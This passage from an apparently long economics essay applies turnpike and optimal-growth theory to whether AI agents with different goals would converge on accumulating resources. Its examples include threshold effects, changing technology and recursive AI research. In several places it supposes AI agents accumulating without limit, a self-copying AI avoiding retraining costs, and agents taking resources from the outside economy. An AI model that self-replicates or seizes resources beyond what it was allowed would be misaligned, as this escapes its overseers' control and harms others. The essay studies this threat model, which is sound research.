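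Fixed consumption does not change this, because it takes a shrinking share of a growing economy. A short horizon could change it, because with priced labour the economy takes more than six years to quadruple its energy output and is still approaching the ray at that point. Two planners with three-year deadlines might make different investments from the first day.

### The assumptions

Most of Binder's assumptions are also those of the classical theorem.

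| Assumption | Form in the posts | How Binder treats departures from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed techniques | Each sector keeps its present methods, except that machines replace workers | He considers the resulting growth rate conservative |
| Constant returns | Ten times the output takes ten times the inputs and capital | He ignores savings from larger scale, and tests higher mining costs in Part 1 |
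| No new trade | Exports are zero in Part 1, and net exports stay at today's level in Part 2 | He tries no alternative |
| One planner | One program directs investment in every sector | He tries lower rates of reinvestment |
| No rival | Nobody else competes for inputs or attacks the planner's capital | He discusses competition but does not model it |

The first assumption mainly affects how fast the economy grows. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raises the estimated growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year by letting the economy choose among techniques that exist now or existed in the past. The last three assumptions matter more for claim (c), that accumulation puts agents in conflict with others, because under them there is no one else for the planner to trade with, steal from or fear.

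Binder thinks rivalry would matter in practice. In Part 1 he points out that a model with a single planner describes an isolated economy, whereas real firms and countries compete. He imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. He argues from this that competition would push countries to reinvest more. But in his example, neither country affects the other's growth.

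### Objections from readers

One LessWrong reader thought it would be difficult to double the production of advanced chips every year. Binder replied that Part 1 was about how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of capital. He said that chips would be a small part of that capital, and that the economy could offset long lead times by building more chipmaking capacity. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. The reader still doubted that more spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that the limit might appear after the fourth doubling if not at the first.

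The assumption about trade strengthens this objection. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, another LessWrong post, ASML can make about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. That post assumes there are no humanoid robots, so the limit might be looser in Binder's economy. If net exports cannot change, a growing American economy would have to pay for more of these machines with extra exports or learn to build them itself, and the American input-output tables contain no technique for building them. A chip shortage would slow growth and shift the ray towards chipmaking, but it would not undermine goal-independence, because agents with different goals would all want more chip factories.

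Another reader asked who would buy all the output, arguing that if people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things, and nobody needs a new car every other day. A different commenter compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth does not depend on whether the native animals want the products. The commenter added that arms races and projects to remake the world can absorb any amount of output. The reader accepted that such things could happen but did not see them as the normal continuation of today's economy.

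Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers. He also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings before ordinary wants could set a limit. Beyond that point, growth depends on somebody wanting a larger economy for other reasons. Binder's model assumes a planner who wants one, but it gives no reason to expect people or AI systems to share that goal. A commenter who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, similarly concluded that his work shows explosive industrial growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

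## What happens under increasing returns?

Binder's calculation assumes constant returns, but many real processes have increasing returns, so output rises by a larger proportion than inputs. A railway, for instance, carries nobody until the track reaches the next town. Increasing returns violate convexity. The average of building the whole railway and building nothing is half a railway, which doesn't carry half the passengers.

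### Why supporting prices can disappear

Radner's proof starts from prices at which no process can multiply the value of the stocks by more than the growth factor, g. Under increasing returns, such prices may not exist. Suppose a planner can build either a dam or a mine but has enough stocks for only one at a time. The dam would leave her with 10 more units of power and 5 fewer units of ore than balanced growth at factor g, and the mine would leave her with 10 more units of ore and 5 fewer units of power. The dam meets the price condition only if a unit of ore is worth at least twice as much as a unit of power, and the mine meets it only if a unit of power is worth at least twice as much as a unit of ore. No positive prices satisfy both requirements.

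Convex technology rules this conflict out, because the planner could build half a dam and half a mine and finish 2.5 units ahead in both goods, which the definition of g makes impossible. Under increasing returns, half a dam may produce far less than half the power. If it does, the region of feasible results has a dent in it, and no flat surface separates that region from the corner where every good is in surplus.

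Without prices, the later steps of the proof have no way to measure what a planner loses by leaving the ray. Majumdar and Nermuth (1982), in *Dynamic Optimization in Non-Convex Models with Irreversible Investment*, give this as one reason why they needed new techniques. (Decreasing returns are less of a problem here, because they leave convexity intact.)

The conclusion could still be true even though the proof fails. Economists studied what planners do under increasing returns using models with only one good.

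### Thresholds in a one-good economy

Colin Clark's 1971 study of renewable resources may be the earliest example. In a fishery, a sparse population may breed poorly, a larger one grows quickly, and a crowded one runs out of food. A graph of next year's stock against this year's is then S-shaped, with increasing returns at first and decreasing returns later. Skiba's *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (1978) applied the same shape to the capital of a whole economy.

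Under such a curve, two economies with the same technology and preferences can head for different long-run states because one started with more capital. The level of capital that divides them is called a threshold stock or Skiba point. According to *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2019), Skiba suggested that the threshold exists, and W. Davis Dechert and Kazuo Nishimura proved in 1983 that it does for a certain range of discount rates.

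The planner in these models, like Ramsey's, values consumption in every period. She has an infinite horizon and discounts the future. With a discount rate of 20%, she gives up a unit of consumption now only if she gets at least 1.2 units next period.

Suppose the good is grain, which she can eat or plant. Each of the first 100 units planted yields 1.1 units next period, each of the next 100 yields 1.4, and any unit beyond 200 yields 0.5. Apart from discounting, she values every unit she eats equally, as in Clark's model. If she plants 200 units, she harvests 250, so she can eat 50 and plant 200 again forever. Planting any other amount each period would let her eat less.

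At a discount rate of 20%, a planner's behavior changes at a starting stock of about 95 units. A planner who starts with 94 units eats them all immediately and has nothing afterwards. One who starts with 96 plants everything for six periods, eats about 40 units in the seventh, and eats 50 in every period after that.

| Discount rate | Threshold stock | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | None | Builds up to 200 from any starting stock |
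| 12% | About 1 | Builds up from above the threshold, eats everything from below it |
| 15% | About 32 | The same |
| 20% | About 95 | The same |
| 25% | 200 | Eats everything from below 200, and is indifferent from there up |
| More than 25% | None | Eats everything, whatever she starts with |

The starting stock therefore matters only at intermediate levels of patience. A very patient planner builds up from any start because even the least productive units yield enough to compensate her for waiting. A very impatient planner never builds up, because planting 200 units to harvest 250 returns only 25%. Akao and colleagues prove, for an S-shaped technology and a planner who prefers steady consumption, that the threshold rises continuously with the discount rate until it meets the higher long-run stock and disappears. The grain economy follows the same pattern.

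Kamihigashi and Roy (2003), in *A Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Model of Optimal Growth*, analyze the direction of a path with what they call a gain function. For a planted amount x and a harvest f(x), it is

gain = f(x) ÷ (1 + discount rate) − x.

They prove that a planner who prefers steady consumption and is not already at rest moves only in a direction in which a higher gain is eventually available. Kamihigashi and Roy (2004), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology*, prove a similar result for planners who, like the grain planner, value every unit equally. At a discount rate of 20%, the gain is 0 for planting nothing, about −8 for planting 100 units and about +8 for planting 200. A planner with about 100 units can therefore find higher gains in both directions, and her exact starting stock determines whether the climb to 200 is worth the wait. At 10%, the gain never falls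 as planting rises from 0 to 200, so she has no reason to run the stock down.

Prices can't support the best plan in this economy either. The planner who starts with 96 units does best to plant about 118 in the third period, but only as a step towards planting more later, and no price makes 118 the most profitable amount. If a unit of next period's grain is worth less than 0.8 units of today's, planting nothing is most profitable, and if it is worth more than 0.8, planting at least 200 is. At exactly 0.8, planting nothing and planting 200 both break even, while planting 118 loses almost 10 units.

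For planners who prefer steady consumption, the upper limit of the middle range also depends on how strong that preference is. In a numerical example, Akao and colleagues use a technology whose highest average return is 12.6% and whose highest return on an extra unit of capital is 16.3%. A planner with a fairly strong preference for steady consumption finds the higher long-run stock worth maintaining at discount rates up to 16.3%, while one with a weaker preference stops maintaining it at a lower rate. So two planners with the same stock, technology and discount rate can move in opposite directions because one prefers steady consumption more strongly.

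A more complicated technology can have several thresholds. Majumdar and Nermuth study production functions with any finite number of stretches of increasing and decreasing returns. They find that the capital stock always moves in one direction along a best path. Under a mild technical condition, thresholds divide the possible starting stocks into intervals, and all best paths that start in the same interval lead to the same long-run stock.

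In the grain economy, a shortage of two units at the start can change the economy's whole later path. In the convex economies described earlier, a planner who started with 90 units of one good and 10 of the other lost some output but then joined the same ray as every other planner.

### When patience restores a common destination

Majumdar and Nermuth also show that if the planner's discount rate is low enough, every best path leads to the same long-run stock, whatever stock she has at the start. As the discount rate approaches zero, this long-run stock approaches the one that maximizes sustainable consumption, which is 200 in the grain economy. In that economy, any discount rate up to 10% is low enough for every best path to lead to the same stock.

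Their result requires a single best stock, and every smaller stock must be able to more than reproduce itself. Suppose instead that each of the first 100 units of grain yielded only 0.9. Planting 125 units would yield exactly 125, and any smaller amount would shrink even if the planner ate nothing. A planner with 120 units could then never reach 200, however patient she was.

Kamihigashi and Roy extend the convergence result to technologies in which output can jump suddenly, as when one more machine completes a production line. They call the smallest stock that maximizes sustainable consumption the golden rule stock. For a given starting stock and any chosen distance, a sufficiently patient planner ends up within that distance of the golden rule stock. They too assume that every stock up to the golden rule level can grow.

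Both pairs of researchers allow investment to be irreversible, so that a planner cannot consume a factory faster than it wears out. If she starts with more than the golden rule stock, she may have to go through many periods of low consumption to reach it. She may do better to stay above it if a larger stock supports equally high consumption. Kamihigashi and Roy argue that such cases are unusual because a slight change in the technology would make the two consumption levels unequal.

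If a larger stock always supports more sustainable consumption, no finite stock maximizes it. Kamihigashi and Roy find that in this case, as an agent becomes more patient and its discount rate approaches zero, the best path either grows without bound or settles at an arbitrarily large stock.

At a fixed discount rate, unbounded growth and collapse can both occur in the same economy. Suppose every unit of grain beyond the first 100 yielded 1.4, without limit. Consider a planner with a discount rate of 20% who values a doubling of her consumption equally at every level. By Kamihigashi and Roy's conditions, she lets a small enough stock dwindle to nothing but expands a large enough one forever. In a convex one-good economy with smooth functions, unbounded growth would happen from every starting stock or from none. (The grain planner who values every unit equally would have no best plan at all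 in this case, since with a large stock she could always do better by waiting another period before eating.)

As in other Ramsey models, goal-independence is narrow here. Sufficiently patient planners approach the same stock even if they differ in how much they dislike uneven consumption, but with only one good in the model, they can't differ over which goods they want, such as ships or grain.

### Planners who care only about the last day

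A final-state planner with one good wants the largest possible stock on the last day, so she plants everything every period, which Majumdar and Nermuth call pure accumulation. The thresholds that come from impatience disappear. If she starts with the 94 units that the impatient planner ate at once, she has more than 200 after six periods. Only a physical obstacle could keep her stock from growing, such as a yield of 0.9 per unit on the first 100 units planted.

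Over a long horizon, her stock passes 200 units and approaches 300, the most the land can maintain when she eats nothing. A planner who valued consumption would hold less in the long run. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* proves that if such a planner's best path converges, its limit is no higher than the smallest golden rule stock, which here is 200. The theorem makes no assumption about the curvature of the technology or of the planner's preferences, so it holds under increasing returns. An agent that wants a steady flow of something therefore has a reason to stop accumulating well before one that wants the largest final total.

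Majumdar and Nermuth connect the two kinds of planner by studying one who values consumption but must also leave a required stock at the end. Raising the requirement never makes her invest less in any period, even if the technology and her tastes change from period to period. At the highest requirement she can meet, she has to invest everything in every period, as a final-state planner would.

Under increasing returns with several goods, a final-state planner may have to specialize, and what she specializes in could depend on what she wants at the end.

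### Two specialized routes

Suppose a planner starts with 100 units of general equipment. She can turn it into 100 units of A-goods, which grow by a factor of 1.30 per period, or 100 units of B-goods, which grow by a factor of 1.25. Each option requires at least 100 units, so she cannot start with both. At any time she can convert A-goods into B-goods, but she loses half of what she converts.

A planner who wants A-goods takes route A. A planner who wants B-goods can either produce them directly or take route A and convert everything to B-goods on the last day.

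| Periods | B-goods from route B | B-goods from route A, converted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 931 | 689 |
| 17 | 4,441 | 4,325 |
| 18 | 5,551 | 5,623 |
| 30 | 80,779 | 131,000 |

Route A gains 4% on route B every period, since 1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04. Conversion halves the result, so route A is ahead only when 1.04ⁿ exceeds 2, which takes 18 periods. If the horizon is at least that long, both planners take route A and are indistinguishable until the last day, because converting earlier would give up some of the faster growth.

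The last step of Radner's proof gives the same answer. The growth factor for a period on route B is 3.8% lower than on route A, and the comparison path delivers half of what the ceiling would permit. The bound is then log 0.5 ÷ log (1.25 ÷ 1.30), or 17.7, so the planner who wants B-goods can spend at most 17 periods off route A. The inequality holds without convexity because no process here grows faster than 1.30, so growth still has a ceiling. The turnpike conclusion can therefore hold when increasing returns level off once a route is large enough, even though such returns invalidate the usual proof.

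The conclusion fails if the two routes grow equally fast, and if they grow almost equally fast, it holds only over a very long horizon. If both grew by a factor of 1.30, the planner who wanted B-goods would take route B from the first day, because she would lose half her stock by taking route A and gain nothing. If conversion were impossible, the conclusion would fail at every horizon. Both problems also arise under constant returns, but a planner who wanted some of both goods could then at least divide her equipment and run both routes from the start.

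The other difference from the convex case is that the starting stock can determine which route a planner takes. Suppose a second planner also wants B-goods but already has 100 units of them, and converting B-goods into A-goods loses half as well. She can't switch to route A immediately, because 50 units would be too few to run it. She has to stay on route B for four periods, until she has 244 units, and then convert them into 122 units of A-goods. Since she loses half again when she converts back on the last day, switching gives her more B-goods only if the horizon is at least 40 periods. For horizons between 18 and 39 periods, the two planners take different routes to the same goal because they started with different stocks. Over the same horizons, a planner who wants A-goods and one who wants B-goods would take the same route if they both started with general equipment.

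Over 40 periods or more, all these planners use route A most of the time. A starting point can matter for much longer if growth factors keep rising with size. An agent that halves its stock to change routes would then also slow its growth, and it might never catch up with the stock it would have had without switching, even if the new route were better at every size. The turnpike inequality does not apply in that case because growth has no fixed ceiling.

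### Scale economies and AI agents

Training is an important source of increasing returns in frontier AI, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. If training cost as much as running 1,000 copies for a year, it would double the cost per copy for a developer that ran 1,000 copies for a year, but add only 1% for one that ran 100,000. Research also has increasing returns, since a discovery costs the same whether one factory uses it or a thousand do.

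This kind of scale economy levels off because each extra copy still needs its own chips and electricity. A large operation therefore has nearly constant returns, as the two routes do once they are big enough to run. This scale economy is also mostly an obstacle for newcomers. An AI system that could copy itself would not need to pay for its training again, so it might start above a threshold that would stop a new developer. It could still face other thresholds, such as the cost of a chip factory.

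Increasing returns weaken the analogy for claim (a), that agents with different goals act alike, but do not destroy it. Agents with different goals can still take the same route, but only if it is clearly faster than the alternatives, its products can be converted into what each agent wants, and the horizon is long enough to make up for what is lost in conversion. The agents must also start from similar positions or have enough time to overcome the difference. Over moderate horizons, what an agent already owns might predict its behavior better than what it ultimately wants. Even if agents take different routes, instrumental convergence can still hold if every route needs the same broad kinds of resources, as with the two designs of power plant.

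How increasing returns affect claim (b), that agents accumulate, depends on what the agents value. A final-state planner accumulates under any returns, and increasing returns make each addition to the stock more productive, at least until they level off. They can also give competing agents a reason to race for scale. An impatient agent that values results along the way may do better by using up its stock if it starts below a threshold. The same agent with a larger stock might accumulate for as long as the technology allows. If an AI system uses up a small budget, that is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with a large one.

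## What happens when technology changes along the way?

Methods of production change over time in economies of any scale, but the last three steps of Radner's proof assume that they stay the same. How much of his conclusion still holds depends on whether the planner foresees the changes and whether she can cause them herself.

### A common path that moves

The mildest case is change that everyone foresees and nobody controls. In the first two-good economy, making a unit of either good used up 0.2 units of that good and 0.4 of the other. Suppose a better technology arrives for the last two periods, so that a unit of good 1 needs only 0.1 units of each good, and a unit of good 2 needs 0.4 units of good 1 and 0.1 of good 2. Each planner can still work backwards from what she wants. A planner who wants to end with 1,000 units of good 1 needs 100 units of each good a period earlier, and 50 units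 of good 1 and 20 of good 2 the period before that.

| Periods before the end | Technology for the next period | Share of good 1, first planner | Share of good 1, second planner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | New | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | New | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Old | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Old | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Four periods from the end, the planners agree on a mix of goods about as closely as they did when technology never changed, but the mix itself is different. The old technology's ray has equal amounts of the two goods, while the new one's has two units of good 1 for each unit of good 2. Both planners leave the old ray before the new technology arrives because they need suitable stocks ready when it does. An observer who knew only the old technology might mistake one planner's early move for a clue to what that planner wanted, although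 the other planner makes nearly the same move.

The planners agree because any collection of goods requires a blend of the inputs for good 1 and good 2. Under the old technology, good 1 makes up a third of the inputs for one good and two thirds of the inputs for the other. One period back, every planner's share of good 1 must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever she wants. Another period back, the range narrows to between 4/9 and 5/9.

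Each step back multiplies the stocks by a matrix of input requirements whose entries are all positive. Multiplying two collections of goods by such a matrix always brings their proportions closer together, where the gap is measured as the difference between the logarithms of their ratios of good 1 to good 2. Both technologies here cut that gap to a third or less in each period. Switching from one to the other changes the mix that the planners approach, but the gap still narrows.

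But the narrowing can fade if progress makes the goods independent of each other. For example, making each good might take half as much of the other good as of itself in the first period, with that fraction halving in every later period. All the entries would remain positive, but however long the horizon, the two planners' shares would differ by at least 12 percentage points on the first day, 36 points one period later and 61 points the period after that. Goal-independence under foreseen change therefore requires that the goods continue to depend on each other.

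Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, worked out how much of the classical theory remains when production possibilities change over time. He studied long efficient paths of accumulation, where a path is efficient if no other path ends with more of every good. He found that these paths are close to each other most of the time, even if they aim at very different final stocks, provided that a blend of two ways of making a good always beats using either alone, by a margin that does not vanish as technology changes. However, the turnpike becomes difficult to compute. An outsider could predict that two agents will hold similar stocks in ten years but be unable to predict what those stocks will be, because they depend on techniques that do not exist yet.

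*A Tractable Framework for Analyzing a Class of Nonstationary Markov Models* (2020) describes a similar difficulty in other economic models. When their parameters drift, a solution needs a separate decision rule for each of infinitely many periods. There are a few exceptions. If technical progress has the same effect as adding workers, economists can rewrite the standard growth model as one that never changes, and it has a balanced path. The two-good economy also has an exception. If every input requirement fell by half, the growth factor would double and the ray would stay where it was.

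McKenzie proved his 1976 theorem for the Ramsey family, in which planners value what they receive along the way. He replaces the ray with an optimal path and derives prices for each period at which no alternative does better. An alternative keeps losing value at these prices for as long as it stays well away from the optimal path. If a planner on another optimal path could have reached the first path's stocks, she would not have accepted unlimited losses by staying away. The two paths must therefore converge, whether or not the economy has a balanced path. The theorem requires planners to have the same preferences, as is usual in this family, so Keeler's result is more relevant to agents with different final goals.

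### Technology that approaches a limit

The turnpike is again a fixed ray if technology eventually settles down. Panek (2023), in *"Very strong" turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy*, also lets the planner invest in improving the technology. In each period she divides her output between inputs for next period's production and investment in techniques. If she invests nothing, the set of feasible processes stays the same, and investing more either enlarges the set or leaves it unchanged. A limit technology contains every process that any investment plan could make available. The turnpike consists of the mixes that grow fastest under that limit technology, even though the planner may start with a much worse one.

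Panek proved in 2022 that a planner who cares about final stocks stays near this turnpike except for a number of periods that does not depend on the horizon. Under the newer theorem, once her best path reaches the turnpike, it also stays there, except possibly in the last period.

Radner's bound shows why it helps for technology to approach a limit. In the economy with a growth factor of 1.2, the planner who started with 90 units of one good and 10 of the other could be off the ray for at most 21 periods. If the growth factor instead starts 10% below 1.2 and the shortfall halves every period, the comparison path finishes at most 19% below where it would have finished under the limit technology, whatever the horizon. This lowers c from 0.10 to 0.08 and raises the bound to 23 periods. If the shortfall shrinks more slowly, from 10% to 5%, then 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the losses keep accumulating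 and the bound rises slowly with the horizon. It is 26 periods for a horizon of 50 and 30 for a horizon of 5,000.

Panek admits that the existence of a limit technology is open to doubt, or at least hard to verify. His model also leaves out depreciation, so a planner who stops investing keeps the techniques she has. The newer theorem also requires the planner to reach the limit growth rate at some date, which she cannot do if technology improves forever and only approaches its limit. Several of his earlier papers don't assume a limit, but in those papers technology improves without investment.

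Planners with opposed goals can both want the same research. Suppose that, in the earlier economy with a growth factor of 1.2, a discovery would raise the factor to 1.25 without moving the ray, but would use up half the planner's stocks. After 17 periods, she would have caught up with where she would have been without it, whichever good she wants. Planners with different goals would therefore all accept the discovery if at least 17 periods remained, and all refuse it if fewer remained. They would disagree about a discovery that was useful only for making one of the goods on the last day.

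### Change that nobody foresees

If the new technology in the first example arrives without warning, planners on the old ray hold the wrong stocks. Suppose a planner has 50 units of each good and a long time left when it arrives. The new ray has twice as much of good 1 as of good 2, so she can use all of her good 1 but only 25 units of her good 2, and the rest perishes. With foresight she would have held about 67 units of good 1 and 33 of good 2, and she would be a third richer in every later period. But the loss happens once, and with a growth factor of 3.33 it sets her back only about a quarter of a period. A surprise does more damage if it makes a whole class of equipment useless.

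A planner who knows that such surprises are possible has a reason to hold stocks with many uses. Suppose specialized equipment grows by a factor of 1.30 per period and general equipment by 1.25, and the planner can divide each period's output freely between them. Each period, there is some chance that a new technique makes the existing specialized equipment worthless. To maximize her expected final stock, she should hold only general equipment if that chance exceeds 3.8%.

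At a chance of 1%, the same planner would hold only specialized equipment, but a planner who values every doubling of her final stock equally would put just 74% of her output into it. Under uncertainty, therefore, agents who want exactly the same good can still invest differently because their attitudes to risk differ.

Uncertainty about future technology also brings the theorem closer to instrumental convergence in one respect. Resources such as energy and computing power would probably remain useful under many different technologies, so an agent that expects its machines to become obsolete has more reason to hold these resources than an agent in an economy that never changes.

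### When research feeds on itself

So far, better technology has meant a new growth factor, or a series of them leading to a limit. If machines can do research, growth itself might accelerate, because a larger economy can afford more research and research makes the economy larger. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the conditions under which this happens. Many of the models they discuss use an equation of the form

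growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β,

where A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or have to wait for each other's results.

With a fixed number of human researchers, A^β keeps rising and R does not, so growth slows. If machines take over research but people still do the other work, R rises with the capital stock, capital rises with output, and output rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, slows if it is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. The table shows an economy whose technology initially grows at 10% a year.

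| λ − β | Effect of each doubling of technology on its growth rate | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves it | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0 | None | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 | Doubles it | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings take only ten years in total. The equation therefore gives infinite output on a definite date, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. Such an economy has no balanced path, because balanced growth has a constant growth factor and this economy's growth factor eventually exceeds any constant. A final-state problem whose horizon extends past that date also has no best plan, since many different plans would produce infinite stocks. Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Trammell and Korinek mention two likely reasons,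 a finite pool of possible technologies and a growing shortage of natural resources.

In an intermediate case, machines can build more machines without human labour, and technology improves at a steady rate. The economy's growth rate then grows exponentially. Output is finite on every date, but there is still no balanced path. A fixed natural resource can restore a balanced path. If land and minerals account for a constant 5% of income, the economy's growth rate settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress.

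### How strong is the feedback?

Economists estimate λ ÷ β by comparing how fast technology has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain even constant growth without a growing population. Another estimate is about 3/5, which allows for the average ability of researchers falling as their numbers have risen.

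The ratio is very different in some fields. The semiconductor research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which implies a ratio of about 5. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought estimate that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than that, so the ratio is above 1. Both figures assume that all the progress came from the field's own researchers, and none from other inputs or from discoveries made elsewhere. If software improved partly because companies bought more chips for experiments, the estimate overstates the researchers' contribution.

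Automating production as well makes acceleration easier. Let α measure how strongly output responds to capital, so that a 1% increase in capital raises output by α%. With a fixed population and fully automated research, growth is hyperbolic if

λ ÷ (1 − α) > β.

At the economy-wide ratio of 1/3, this requires α above 2/3. Capital's share of income, the usual measure of α, is about one third today. If machines did all the work and natural resources took 5% of income, capital's share would be 95%, and the condition would hold easily. Trammell and Korinek report that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek have generalized this condition to a model in which better hardware and better software can both increase the number of virtual researchers.

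Even if λ is smaller than β, automating research could cause a long burst of growth. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total capacity of Nvidia chips in existence has doubled about every ten months for six years. Such a burst might last for the whole horizon of an agent that plans ten or twenty years ahead, and the economy's eventual growth rate would then be of little use in working out the agent's best plan.

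Several things could limit the feedback. If experiments have to be done in sequence, adding researchers raises the growth rate only up to a ceiling, and long-run growth is constant. Research might also need data that only ordinary economic activity can provide, in which case even ten million brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy. Competition could also discourage research. In some models, firms invest in research for the profits they earn until a rival overtakes them, and faster progress makes those profits too short-lived to justify the investment. A single planner who owned the whole economy would not have this problem, so she might do more research than a market would.

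### Old techniques and building times

Reviving old techniques, like discovering new ones, can raise the growth factor. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets his planner do this and finds that the American economy's capacity to reproduce itself has declined. If labour had been free throughout, the fastest possible rate of balanced growth would have more than halved between 1947 and 2017. Most progress in manufacturing replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more capital per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill may therefore be a better design than a 2017 one for an economy where labour is almost free.

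A planner who kept a record of every old method would never lose growth in this way, because she could ignore any new technique that didn't suit her. Panek's model assumes that old methods stay available, since its set of feasible processes can only expand. Binder's planner picks the cheapest recipe for each comparable good from five years of American data. With realistic construction times, her growth rate is between about 1.1 and 1.8 a year, depending on how many goods Binder treats as comparable and what other savings he allows.

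One of those savings comes from dropping offices and other things that exist only for human workers, which on its own raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Another comes from building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of its working life. These changes move the ray, but planners with different goals would have the same reasons to make them.

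Construction times limit growth, and better techniques do not easily remove that limit. If each unit of capital in the earlier one-sector example could produce 5 units of new capital a year, still with a one-year lag, doubling that to 10 would raise the growth rate only from 1.33 to 1.75. Binder assumes that AI would eliminate regulatory delays and cut building times to the fastest yet demonstrated, but concrete would still need time to set and crops would still need time to grow.

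If research depends on new physical capital, a fixed delay also prevents infinite output in finite time, because this year's machines can come only from last year's finite output. This limit need not apply to software, since an improved program can run immediately on existing chips.

Natural resources could limit growth sooner than it appears. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard resource constraint will bind in the foreseeable future, noting that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew as fast as output, at Binder's central estimate of a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, it would increase 5,000-fold in four to nine years.

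### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek found no sign of a growth explosion in economic data. Capital and labour still complemented each other, and growth was not accelerating. They considered this poor evidence against a coming explosion, because if the acceleration starts inside AI research, ordinary statistics would show few early signs.

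Measures of AI systems themselves have changed faster. The review cites a finding by the research organization METR that the length of task AI systems can handle had been doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, puts it at roughly four months. It also says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

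Neither trend shows how strong the feedback is. Doubling times would probably shorten if AI systems were speeding up research, but more chips and more human researchers could also shorten them. The figure for code comes from Anthropic itself and measures how much of one task the company has automated. If writing code took up a fifth of researchers' time, doing it instantly would make research only 25% faster. To estimate the strength of the feedback, one would need to know how much more slowly the techniques would have improved without the AI systems' help.

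### Goals and accumulation

Changing technology damages Radner's proof more than it damages claim (a), that agents with different goals act alike. Agents who foresee the same changes can still follow the same path, which shifts as technology changes, and most of them would want research that raises growth for every good. They would act less alike if they had different beliefs about future technology or different attitudes to risk. Even two agents with the same goal could then accumulate different things for most of the horizon.

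Accelerating growth creates another difficulty. An agent that follows the common path has to convert its stocks into what it wants before the end, and the faster the economy grows, the more growth it gives up by stopping to convert. If conversion takes six months, the agent ends up with 29% less stock when the economy doubles every year, and 98% less when it doubles every month. In Radner's terms, c shrinks as the horizon grows, and the number of periods off the common path need not stay within a fixed limit. An agent might do better to build what it wants from the start, even by a slower method, unless research also shortens the conversion.

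Technical progress mostly strengthens claim (b), that agents accumulate. A final-state planner accumulates with or without it. Planners who value consumption along the way could in principle save less when returns rise, because they expect to be richer later. Trammell and Korinek show that this can't prevent growth from accelerating if the return on capital keeps rising exponentially, unless the planner's preference for steady consumption also strengthens without limit, and fast enough. A return that keeps rising this way eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate, so an impatient agent that would run down its stocks under today's technology might start to accumulate as technology improves, provided it still has something left to invest.

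## What happens when the agent can trade with, or take from, the world outside?

The planners discussed so far had to make everything they used, because von Neumann's economy is closed. An AI agent would start out in a much larger economy, where it could buy most of what it needed, or perhaps steal it. Radner's ceiling on growth doesn't hold there, since the agent can obtain inputs it did not produce the period before.

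### A small agent in a large market

The simplest case is an agent that can buy, sell, borrow and lend as much as it likes at prices it is too small to affect. In *The Theory of Interest*, the economist Irving Fisher (1930) worked out how such an agent should invest.

His example is a landowner who can use a piece of land in three ways. Mining pays $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until the mine runs out. Farming pays $450 a year forever. Forestry pays nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, then $500 a year forever. At an interest rate of 5%, mining is worth $9,110 today, farming $9,000 and forestry $8,820.

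An owner who wants a steady income does better to mine than to farm. He can lend out most of the early profits and later live on the interest, which gives him $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than farming. An owner who prefers forestry's pattern of income can also mine and lend, and will eventually get $516 a year instead of $500. Each owner first picks the use with the highest present value and then trades the proceeds for the income he wants, a result known as the Fisher separation theorem. Smith (1996) notes in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets* that investors with different tastes can therefore leave production decisions to a manager who knows nothing about those tastes.

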